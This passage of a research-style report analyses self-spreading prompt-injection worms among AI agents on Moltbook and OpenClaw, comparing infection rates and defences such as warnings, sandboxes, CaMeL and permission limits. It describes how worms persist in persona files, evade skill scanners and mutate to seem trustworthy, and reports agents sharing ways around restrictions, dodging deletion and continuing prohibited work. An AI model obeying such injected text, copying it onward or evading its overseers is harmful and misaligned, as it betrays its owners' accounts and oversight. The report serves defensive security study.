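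The infection rate also depended on where an agent saved the instructions. Agents that put them in their persona file, which the runtime loads automatically, infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved them elsewhere. The rate was lower for the second group mostly because those agents never brought the subject up again.

Among the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, even when the researchers put the attack in its persona file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect with the action attacks as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will resist.

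OpenAI found a related weakness in its own models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on OpenAI's 25 September post, describes an email that got an assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, including the hidden instruction. The email worked on GPT-5.4-mini, and a more elaborate version using Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, first found such attacks in June during GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI now uses them in training, so later models should resist them better.

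These results show that closed models are not immune, but they don't measure the rate of spread, because the automated attacker only had to make one agent repeat the instruction where others could read it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

### A short warning and a copy of Moltbook

The simplest defence in *Mind Viruses* was a short paragraph in the agent's persona file, warning that some messages are designed to spread and telling the agent to refuse any message that asked it to do something and pass the message on. With this warning, the four action attacks stopped spreading. Some agents also persuaded an infected agent to remove the attack's instructions from its file, which in the epidemic model would raise *g* as well as lower *s*.

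The researchers then tried to get around the warning with more than 150 new attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first agent, and the most successful one infected that agent in about 5% of attempts. The warning works well because an attack of this kind has to include instructions to repeat it, which is what the warning describes.

The *Mind Viruses* warning might not work as well against AgentWorm, whose request looks like ordinary configuration. The strongest written safety rules that Zhang and colleagues tried reduced AgentWorm's success only from 65% to 37%. Those rules told agents not to change their files at a stranger's request but did not mention self-spreading messages. Neither study tested the warning against AgentWorm.

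The researchers also built Clawstagram, a private site that imitates Moltbook. An infected agent could infect another there only by writing its own post. The hostile post was always the newest in the feed, so agents were sure to see it. Some attacks infected the first reader, but none infected a second, even when the message was harmless and the agents had an empty persona file. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and their own posts mixed the instructions with other topics from the site.

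An attack spread only when the researchers added ordinary malicious software. When an agent ran an installation script, the script replaced the agent's persona file with an infected copy, so the agent no longer had to write the instructions down itself. This version spread to the next agent in about 60% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4, and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test longer chains.

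*Mind Viruses* concludes that the risk is "real but currently limited", which fits these results. It also points out that an attacker on Moltbook may have little use for a worm, because any post can already reach any agent and flooding the site is easier. A worm would be more useful inside a company, where only a few agents read outside messages but those agents can talk to others with more access.

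Still, these tests cannot rule out slow spread. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, a worm can persist in the model with five contacts at a success rate just above 1%. To be 95% confident that an attack's true rate is below 1%, a tester would have to see it fail about 300 times in a row.

An attack may also improve as it spreads. When the four action attacks ran for 20 hops, agents changed the wording, and some of the new versions infected more agents than the originals. One successful change added the names of agents that had already passed the message on, which made it look more trustworthy. An attack that spread slowly would have more time to pick up such changes.

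### Evidence of outbreaks outside laboratories

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of prompt injection spreading from agent to agent outside a laboratory. OpenAI said in September that it had seen no sign of its self-copying injections in real incidents. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August and describes confirmed malicious skills in public registries, but no self-propagating outbreak among them.

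*Mind Viruses* reports the most direct search, which covers Moltbook's first seven weeks. The study started with about 1.4 million posts up to 18 March and removed a large spam campaign for a cryptocurrency token. Using keywords and then a model, it found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, written to spread themselves. It then looked for copies and close variants of these posts elsewhere on the site. In almost every case, one or a few accounts had written nearly all the copies and variants.

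The clearest attempt was an invitation to post on a particular board, which some apparently independent agents repeated. Seven accounts with closely matched timing wrote most of the posts. When those accounts stopped, the other agents soon stopped posting too, so the researchers concluded that the invitation had spread no further.

A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer. Its installation command replaced an agent's persona and memory files, much as the software in the Clawstagram test did. But fewer than ten posts containing the command came from agents other than the main promoter, and some of those agents' owners may have found the joke online themselves. The search could not cover agents' private messages or files, or conversations on other platforms, so it could have missed a worm that spread there.

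Agents have spread methods to one another in other real incidents. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe two involving OpenAI's agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. During a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

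In the other incident, agents used a public German programming wiki called DSEWiki to exchange answers to their tasks and ways around restrictions. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 drew on Reuters reporting for its article *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), which describes how the agents made backup copies when an administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. One agent gave its page a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would be among the last deleted.

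These incidents show that agents can find a shared place to write, learn methods from one another and preserve them. They do not show a worm, because no attacker is known to have planted the methods and, according to Wu and colleagues, nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same boards. The agents may have learned the location from one another, received it with their tasks, or found it independently.

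Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents would continue harmful work that another model had begun. In 20 scenarios, four agent setups took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work in progress, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. So an agent that rarely starts harmful work may still continue it. But the record appeared as part of the agent's own earlier work, which probably makes it more persuasive than a stranger's post. The researchers did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on to others.

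A malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models published in a security test was less like a worm, because it stole login details but did not make the systems that ran it publish new copies. Matsuoka reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour.

To confirm an outbreak, an investigator would need to show that one infected agent had infected another without help from the original sender. On Moltbook, the investigator could first check whether new copies of the instructions keep appearing after the operator suspends the accounts that started the campaign. The timing of posts can suggest which agent copied which, but only the owners' workspace files and session records can show whether an agent saved the instructions before sending them on.

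## Choosing where to fix prompt injection

A worm can spread only if agents treat text from other agents as instructions, and most of the attacks on Moltbook exploit the same weakness. Defenders can use training and filters to make agents obey such text less often, or they can limit what an agent can do once it has obeyed. Training has improved quickly but can't guarantee that an agent will ignore injected instructions. Limits can block some actions with certainty, but they also stop agents from doing some of the things their owners use them for.

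### Why no code correction removes the fault

David C (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A parameterised query sends a database its command and the visitor's text separately. The program doesn't have to recognise hostile text, so the method also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

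A language model has no equivalent. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model only predicts the next token from all the text together. It doesn't have separate operations for instructions and data, so a programmer can't keep the two apart.

An agent's runtime can label untrusted data, for example by putting markers around a Moltbook post and telling the model that the text between them comes from a stranger. Microsoft found that such markers make injection harder, but they can't rule it out because they are also text, which the model processes along with everything else. Training a model to prioritize its owner's instructions has the same limitation, because it makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions but still able to. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will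 ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

The NCSC advises treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attack will sometimes succeed, and ask what the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent reads Moltbook and manages its owner's email, a stranger could read and send the owner's email. If the owner can't accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job, according to David C.

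SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and became rare once developers adopted safer defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection if developers keep adding models to applications without planning for such attacks. Recovery may be harder because the safer defaults for SQL injection relied on an existing, complete fix, which prompt injection lacks.

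### What training has achieved

Model developers don't dispute most of this. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Developers argue that failures can become rare enough to tolerate, and they publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from an August 2026 update. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the hostile text arrives through a tool, such as in a web page or an email. The indirect rate is the relevant one for Moltbook, because its posts reach an agent through a tool. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures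 of 7 October for GPT-6 Sol, which imply that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

Anthropic reported a better result in browsers, where Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in July. The Decoder suggested that prompt injection might be solved in that setting. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

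| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
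| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models, because the attacks differ and OpenAI's percentages are averages over attacks, while Gray Swan's allow for repeated attempts. The figures also don't measure how likely a Moltbook post is to take over an agent. Many posts are much cruder than a laboratory's test attacks, and Zenity's agents mostly ignored simple injections. But attackers on Moltbook can keep trying for months, and many owners run weaker models than the ones tested.

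The true failure rate for new scenarios of the same kind could still be above zero. If it were 2%, a tester would see no failures in 129 scenarios about 7% of the time. Anthropic's claim of near immunity is also about its own software. An owner who connects Opus 5 to OpenClaw gets the model but may not get the other protections in Anthropic's products.

Results also vary between tests of the same model. Anthropic wrote in its June system card that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticizes Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both could be right if the model improved on one test and got worse on another. The most useful test for an owner is the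 one closest to what the agent does, which on Moltbook is reading many short posts by strangers while it has access to tools.

Attackers succeed much more often when they get more tries. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February system card for Opus 4.6 shows that in one agent setting without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Newer models do much better on Gray Swan's test, but that test counts only the first 15 attempts, and an attacker on Moltbook can make more.

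Training has made injections less likely to succeed, and a 2% failure rate against strong attacks may be acceptable for an agent that can do little harm. The results don't contradict the NCSC's claim that some risk will always remain. Training against injections also does little about memory pollution, which requires no injected instruction.

### Attackers who study the defence

A defence can look excellent when it is tested only against attacks that were not adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They attacked each defence adaptively, changing the attacks according to how it responded. Some attacks came from automated search and others from people. Most of the defences failed against more than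 90% of the attacks.

The 12 defences included special prompts, extra training and filters that inspect text before or after the model reads it, so the failure extended across several techniques. But the tests used models from 2025, and developers have since added adaptive attacks to training, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate for GPT-6 or Opus 5.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks are an unreliable measure of a defence, because they cover only known attacks and anyone can write a new post on Moltbook within minutes. Before relying on a defence, an operator or owner should find out whether the testers knew how it worked and how many attempts they had.

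### Filtering posts on the platform

A filter on Moltbook's servers would protect every visiting agent, whatever model and runtime its owner had chosen. It would work well against mass-copied posts, such as the 4,999 that one campaign published in a minute, but less well against an attacker who rewrites the text.

David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. An open platform makes rephrasing easier, since an attacker can publish a post from a throwaway account, see whether it stays up, and try again. A second language model could judge each post by its meaning instead of its wording, but it would also be reading hostile text, so the attacker could try to mislead it too.

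A broader filter would remove much more ordinary conversation. At the rates counted earlier, blocking every post with action-inducing language would remove about 1,840 of the roughly 10,000 posts that agents write each day, to stop about 150 that are explicitly malicious. The removed posts would include tutorials and requests for help, which are some of the more useful posts on a site for agents.

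In a small test from the AgentWorm study, Zhang and colleagues adapted their worm to Hermes Agent, a runtime from Nous Research that checks each new skill against more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original harmful actions in every attempt, but after the researchers rewrote them, all three versions passed without a warning. With MiniMax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect, the rewritten worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

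The rate was lower on Hermes because it loads a skill's full text only when the agent opens it, so the harmful step didn't run automatically in each new session. The agent was also more cautious about one of the rewritten actions. The scanner didn't lower the rate, since it let everything through. The part of the skill that told agents to spread it was ordinary prose and matched none of the scanner's rules.

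This scanner checks skills, which are longer and more regular than posts, so posts would probably be harder to filter. A filter for posts is best used to remove more copies of an attack that someone has already identified. The operator can also learn from failed attempts. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so an account that publishes many slightly different versions of the same request deserves attention even if no agent has obeyed it.

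### Designs that keep strangers' text from choosing actions

The NCSC recommends putting most of the effort into fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do. David C cites a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. A stranger on Moltbook can post, comment and vote there but can't open the agent owner's email, so the same should be true of the agent while it is reading the stranger's post.

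*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, presents a more flexible design called CaMeL, which uses two models and a conventional program that enforces the rules. Suppose an owner asks for an email summarising the day's posts on a gardening board.

1. The first model sees the owner's request but none of the posts. It writes a short program to fetch the posts, have them summarised and email the result to the owner.
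2. The second model reads the posts and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. The runtime keeps track of where each piece of data came from, so the summary carries a label showing that it derives from strangers' posts.
4. Before each action, the runtime checks the label against a policy. It may send the summary to the owner, but it won't use an address from one of the posts as the recipient.

A hostile post could still make the summary false or absurd, but it couldn't add a step to the program or change who receives the email, because the first model had written the program before either model read the post. This protection holds even if the second model follows every instruction in the post.

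With this defence, the agent can no longer decide what to do next based on what it has read. On AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. That loss is modest, but most of those tasks begin with a specific request from a user. A heartbeat begins with a general instruction to see what is new on Moltbook and respond to it, so the agent can't write the whole plan in advance.

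CaMeL would therefore suit some Moltbook activities better than others. An agent could read posts, write replies and vote, because these actions form a short list that the owner can approve once. If it found a post about a useful tool, it could tell the owner about the tool but not install it. Many owners would probably accept this limit, but others run an agent mainly because it acts on what it discovers, and they would lose that.

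*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several related designs. In the strictest one, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This leaves little for a hostile post to influence, but it also prevents an agent from holding a conversation on Moltbook, since the agent would have to read what others have written.

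### Permission limits and human approval

An owner can add permission limits to an existing agent without rebuilding it. For example, the owner can give it read-only access to a calendar, restrict its web requests to a few addresses, or stop it from changing its workspace files. The runtime or the outside service enforces these limits, so the wording of a post has no effect on them.

Each limit applies only to the actions it specifies. In Zha and Wang's tests, blocking messages left the saved instructions in place, and blocking file changes did not stop the messages.

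Human approval can cover actions that an owner sometimes wants, such as sending an email to a new address. OpenClaw can ask the owner before it runs a command. Zhang and colleagues collected 14 GitHub reports of problems with this approval system from February to April 2026. One user spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then chose a weaker setting. In another case, choosing "Always Allow" for one harmless command also approved the shell, which can run almost any other command. Maintainers can patch the second problem, but the first comes from how often an agent acts.

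Approval works poorly with a heartbeat, because the agent may need an answer while its owner is asleep. It also works poorly if the request leaves out where the idea came from. An owner who sees only a request to install a certain version of a library has little reason to refuse. The request would be much easier to judge if it also showed that the recommendation came from an unknown Moltbook account. Owners are also less likely to approve everything out of habit if they reserve approval for a few serious actions, such as payments, new recipients and changes to standing instructions.

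### AgentWorm's defence tests

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of defence on OpenClaw using four of their five models. They first added safety rules to the agent's workspace files, using wording from rules that OpenClaw users had published. The first set asked for general caution, such as checking with the owner before acting and never running commands from untrusted content. The second added a rule to treat text from web pages, emails and other users as data. The third also forbade the agent from changing its own workspace files because of a message, a web page or a skill's setup steps. They tested each set in 180 trials.

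| Route of infection | No added rules | General caution | Also treat outside text as data | Also protect workspace files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The second set of rules was barely better than the first, and the difference between 55% and 53% could easily be chance. This is disappointing because telling an agent to treat outside text as data is common advice. The rise from 65% to 75% on the skill route could also be chance, since each figure comes from only 60 trials, though Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for it.

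The third set of rules helped most because it named the action the worm depends on, but it often failed when the worm's instructions were already in the same file. The model then gave both equal authority and tended to follow the worm's instructions, whose numbered steps were more specific. The warning in *Mind Viruses* worked much better, but it was used against attacks that had to include a request for agents to repeat them.

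The researchers then tested two controls that OpenClaw enforces outside the model. One restricted the agent to a short list of file-reading commands or blocked commands altogether. The other ran the agent's tools in a sandbox.

| Defence | Agent saved the instructions | Agent carried out the harmful action | Agent passed the instructions on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Commands restricted or blocked | 75% | 0% | 70% |
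| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking commands stopped the harmful action but hardly slowed the worm's spread. OpenClaw changes files through a separate tool, so an agent that can't run commands can still write the worm's instructions into its workspace. This defence would leave most of the agents spreading the worm, and the harmful action could start as soon as an owner relaxed the restriction. By the study's definition, it still stopped every attack, because an attack succeeds only if it completes all three stages.

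Even the 0% for harmful actions depends on how the researchers built one of them, which fetches new orders from an attacker's website. They describe this action as using the agent's web tool and working even when commands are off. In the defence test, however, it used a command, so the restriction blocked it. A version that used the web tool would probably not have been blocked.

The sandbox stopped all three stages because the agent could change only a temporary copy of its workspace files. OpenClaw discarded the copy when the session ended and started the next one from the clean originals. This worked for every model and route because it didn't depend on the model's judgement. It is the strongest defence in the study, but few owners switch it on.

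The 0% spread rate covers only whether an agent passed on instructions it had saved, which the researchers tested using a new message in a fresh channel. A sandbox should prevent a lasting infection, but an agent that can't save files may still forward a hostile message it has just read, as in Zha and Wang's tests.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox protects the computer it runs on. None of AgentWorm's three harmful actions used the owner's online accounts, so the tests don't measure what happens to those accounts.

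Suppose a hostile post persuades a sandboxed agent to forward the owner's latest invoice to a stranger. The agent uses the owner's credentials to send it through the email provider, without changing any files or running any commands on the owner's computer. The same applies to deleting a document in cloud storage, merging code in an online repository or publishing a private message on Moltbook, and for many owners these accounts are worth more than the computer.

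Anything the owner puts inside the sandbox is exposed too. If the agent needs an API key to do its work and a stranger gets it to follow instructions, it can read the key and send it out through any connection the sandbox allows. A sandbox without internet access would prevent that, but tools inside it couldn't reach Moltbook either.

The sandbox also does nothing about the text in the context window. An agent can read a false claim on Moltbook and repeat it to its owner in the same session without accessing a file. Preventing lasting changes limits memory pollution, but it would presumably also discard notes the owner wants to keep. The owner can instead let the agent write to its real memory file and protect only the files with its standing instructions. This would keep the worm out of the instruction files, where it is usually hidden, but the false software recommendation could still reach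 Friday's session through the memory file.

For these reasons, a sandboxed agent also needs accounts with limited access. The agent could have its own email address instead of the owner's, and a key that can read one code repository but not change it. The email and code hosting services enforce these limits, so they hold even if the agent gets out of the sandbox. The limits make the agent less convenient, because it can no longer answer the owner's mail or finish a job that needs wider access.

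### A patch for the heartbeat

The heartbeat fix proposed for OpenClaw on 16 February treats one symptom. Zhang and colleagues, who built MissClaw, point out that it would prune uneventful heartbeat turns from the session record but leave the shared session in place.

It would still have some value. If it removed both the posts and the agent's closing reply, an owner who later asked the agent to save anything useful would not accidentally save a false claim from an uneventful visit. Such accidental saves are one of the main paths in the MissClaw experiments.

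But the fix would act only after the agent had read the posts. By then the agent could have sent a message, changed a workspace file or written a note to memory. The fix would also keep the turns in which the agent found something to report, and an attacker can write a post that looks important enough to report. And because the heartbeat would still run in the owner's session, the agent would read each post with the owner's earlier conversation in its context. An attacker could use a post to ask for details from that conversation.

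The shared session also makes the NCSC's principle hard to apply. If an agent has only a stranger's privileges while it reads a stranger's text, those restrictions have to last as long as the text stays in the context window. In a shared session, the agent couldn't open its owner's email until someone cleared the session. If the runtime restored the privileges earlier, the text could still influence how the agent used them.

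A better repair would run each heartbeat in its own session, with its own narrow permissions, and pass the owner's session only a short report labeled with its source. OpenClaw has an option to start a fresh session for each run, but that alone doesn't provide the rest, because a false claim can still spread from one session to another through memory files that both load and edit.

### How small chances add up

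Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of obeying each hostile post it reads. If its heartbeat runs every 30 minutes and it reads one hostile post each time, it reads 48 a day. The chance that it resists all 48 is 0.999^48, or about 95.3%, so it has a nearly 5% chance of obeying at least one that day. Over 30 days it reads 1,440 hostile posts, and the chance that it obeys at least one rises to 76%.

In general, if the chance per reading is *p* and the agent reads *n* hostile posts, the chance of at least one success is

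1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Hostile posts read per day | Chance per reading | Chance in one day | Chance in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3% | 77% | Over 99.9% |
| 48 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 76% |
| 48 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.5% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and 48 hostile posts a day is high for Moltbook. The earlier estimate was that about one check in five would include a malicious post, or about ten a day for an agent that checks every 30 minutes. A check every four hours reduces that to 1.2. Checking less often is one of the easiest ways for an owner to reduce the risk, although a single post can still compromise the agent.

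The calculation also assumes that readings are independent, which they probably aren't. A model that ignores a post once will probably ignore it again. If attacks on Opus 4.6 had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries. It took 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. The real monthly risk for one agent could therefore be well below 76%. It could also be higher, since an attacker who learns from failed posts can raise the chance of success per reading.

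For an attacker, it doesn't matter which agent obeys. If 12,000 active agents read one post and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, about 12 will obey, and the attacker only has to publish the post once.

Testing can't easily show that a model is safe enough at this volume. If an agent reads 48 hostile posts a day, keeping the risk of a successful attack over 30 days below 1% requires each reading to have less than about a 1 in 143,000 chance of causing one. A tester would need to see around 430,000 attacks fail in a row to be 95% confident of that, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

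An owner who wants to stay on Moltbook can instead limit the damage a successful attack can do. One way is to run a separate agent there, on its own machine or in a sandbox, with a Moltbook account but no access to the owner's files, email or other agents. The percentages in the table would stay the same, but an attacker who took control of this agent could do little beyond posting under its name and sending its owner misleading reports.

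## Getting fixes installed on independently run agents

A sandbox or a separate account protects an agent only after the owner has set it up. Ordinary software fixes also depend on the owner, because the OpenClaw Foundation can publish a new version but can't install it on anyone's computer. A flaw can therefore remain on many machines for months after a complete fix is published.

### An ordinary flaw and its fix

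CVE-2026-25253 was unrelated to how language models read text and came from a mistake in OpenClaw's Control UI, the web page where an owner manages an agent. The page sends a secret token to gain access to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that holds the agent's settings, credentials and links to messaging apps.

OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) contains the maintainers' description of the attack:

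1. An owner who has logged in to the Control UI clicks a prepared link or visits a hostile website.
2. The Control UI opens and takes a gateway address from the link without checking it.
3. It connects to that address immediately and sends the stored token to the attacker.
4. The attacker uses the token to enter the owner's real gateway, where they can turn off protections such as the sandbox and run commands on the computer.

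Making the gateway reachable only from the owner's computer did not help, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. A small fix now makes the Control UI ask the owner to confirm a new gateway address before connecting.

OpenClaw released the fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The flaw's public record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) dates from 1 February, so owners who updated at once were protected before the record appeared. In an assessment included in that record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that a successful attack gave total control, but that attackers could not automate it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* told readers to update and reported no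 confirmed widespread exploitation.

Renaming the project made outdated copies harder to find. OSV lists the affected package as "clawdbot", the name the project dropped in late January. A company that searched its computers only for "openclaw" could miss the oldest installations, which all needed the fix.

### Counting outdated installations

There seems to be no published count of how many owners installed version 2026.1.29. The closest evidence is scans for gateways that anyone on the internet can reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports more than 21,000 of them on 31 January, the day after the release. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning.

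SecurityScorecard also estimated how many of these machines an outsider could take over by running code on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the number at 12,812 of 40,214, or 32%. SecurityScorecard's article gives 35.4%, probably because its figures come from a dashboard updated every 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine also describes 63% of installations as vulnerable, but doesn't explain what that figure includes.

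In most scans for a vulnerability, the number of exposed machines falls as people install the fix. With OpenClaw the number rose, which SecurityScorecard attributes to new users. The number of machines open to takeover also rose, soon passing 50,000. New users explain this second increase less well, because anyone who installed OpenClaw after 30 January would normally have received the fixed version. The scan may still have been finding older installations, or some people may have installed from old copies.

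The large apparent improvement by late March depends on a doubtful count of exposed installations. *ASTELD* cites about 500,000, of which more than 15,000, or about 3%, were open to takeover through known flaws. Claw Times traces the total to an interview in which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up the current number in Censys's data. Censys itself counted 63,070 on 31 March, using a method that identifies the application running on each machine. If that total is right, 15,000 would be about 24%.

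These scans miss installations that can be reached only from their owner's computer. Those are probably the majority, because OpenClaw keeps its gateway local by default, and CVE-2026-25253 affected them too. An agent needs only outgoing connections to use Moltbook, so many of the agents there would never appear in a scan.

Programs on the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks report their version whenever they connect to one another, which makes it possible to count outdated software directly. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of the computers running Geth, an Ethereum program, were two or more releases behind. Moltbook's operator could likewise ask visiting agents for their OpenClaw version. Owners could easily fake their answers, but most would have no reason to, and the operator would know roughly how many visitors needed an update.

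### Why an owner may not install the fix

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. Of these, 150 arrived in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for earlier ones. Agent owners could not judge each advisory separately, so their only practical policy was to install every release.

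That policy also has a drawback. In a post on OpenClaw's site, Steinberger writes that the maintainers shipped security fixes quickly "even when fast hurt", and accepted that some would break things for ordinary users. An owner whose agent stops working after one update may well delay installing the next one.

Owners who installed only one update were also at risk. According to a later GCVE record, OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31 did not end open sessions when an owner replaced the secret token for a connected device. An owner who suspected a break-in in February could have updated OpenClaw and replaced the token without disconnecting the intruder.

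OpenClaw can update itself, but this feature was off by default in April, according to its documentation, and still off by default in September, according to *Automatic updates*. If an owner turns it on, OpenClaw waits for a built-in delay after each release, lets the agent finish its current work, and then starts a one-minute countdown. After 15 minutes, it installs the update even if the agent is still busy. The owner can postpone this once, by an hour.

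OpenClaw can install updates automatically only if it runs as a managed background service. If the owner started it by hand in a terminal window, it can only show that a new version exists. This notice appears in OpenClaw's log and in the Control UI, so an owner who mostly talks to the agent through a messaging app may not see it.

A direct message to the owner would probably work better. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw found in 2014 in software that encrypts web traffic, researchers told some server operators that their servers were vulnerable. According to *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, this raised the patching rate by about half. OpenClaw could send its warnings to the chat the owner already uses. Moltbook could contact the owners it has verified, but only about 7% of registered agents have a verified owner.

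Warnings to install a fix should go to the agents' owners rather than to the agents. A Moltbook post that tells agents to install an urgent update looks much like the fake prerequisites in malicious skills, and an agent that learned to obey real warnings would be easier to fool with false ones.

### Protections that owners leave off

Installing a new version does not switch on optional protections, and few owners seem to switch them on themselves. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentWorm, searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configuration files. They found 104 files in 88 repositories, and 82 files remained after they removed duplicates and files they couldn't read.

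| Type of file | Files | Restrict commands | Enable the sandbox | Require gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 (81%) |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (14%) |
| Community Docker templates | 7 | 1 (14%) | 0 | 6 (86%) |
| All usable files | 82 | 3 (4%) | 0 | 51 (62%) |

Gateway authentication requires a password or token from anyone who connects, which keeps out strangers who find the gateway on the internet. It does not block a hostile Moltbook post, because the agent fetches the post during a session that the owner has already authorised. The 29 people whose backups required authentication had evidently thought about security, but they had not enabled the sandbox, the only built-in control that stopped AgentWorm from spreading in tests.

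The sample is small and unusual. People who publish their configuration on GitHub may differ from other owners, and almost half of the 104 files were templates for others to copy. Only 14 files came from active deployments. Even if those were a random sample, finding no sandbox in them would be consistent with up to about 23% of all deployments using one.

A configuration file also doesn't show every protection. Some owners run OpenClaw on a separate computer or inside a virtual machine, which the file may not show.

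Zhang and colleagues may also have checked the wrong setting in their survey. They say they looked for `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's documentation puts the sandbox switch under `agents.defaults.sandbox`. If they checked only the first name, they would have missed any owner who used the second. Their statement that nobody enables the sandbox is therefore too strong, although one would expect few owners to turn on a protection that is off by default.

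Zhang and colleagues suggest that owners avoid security controls because they find them tiresome. Their evidence is the 14 GitHub complaints about OpenClaw's approval prompts, including one from the owner who chose a weaker setting to save time. Another user reported that a command-security setting had no effect in version 2026.3.31. The complaints show real problems with the prompts, but they don't show how many owners gave up on approval or never tried it, because people file complaints only when something goes wrong.

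### The defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

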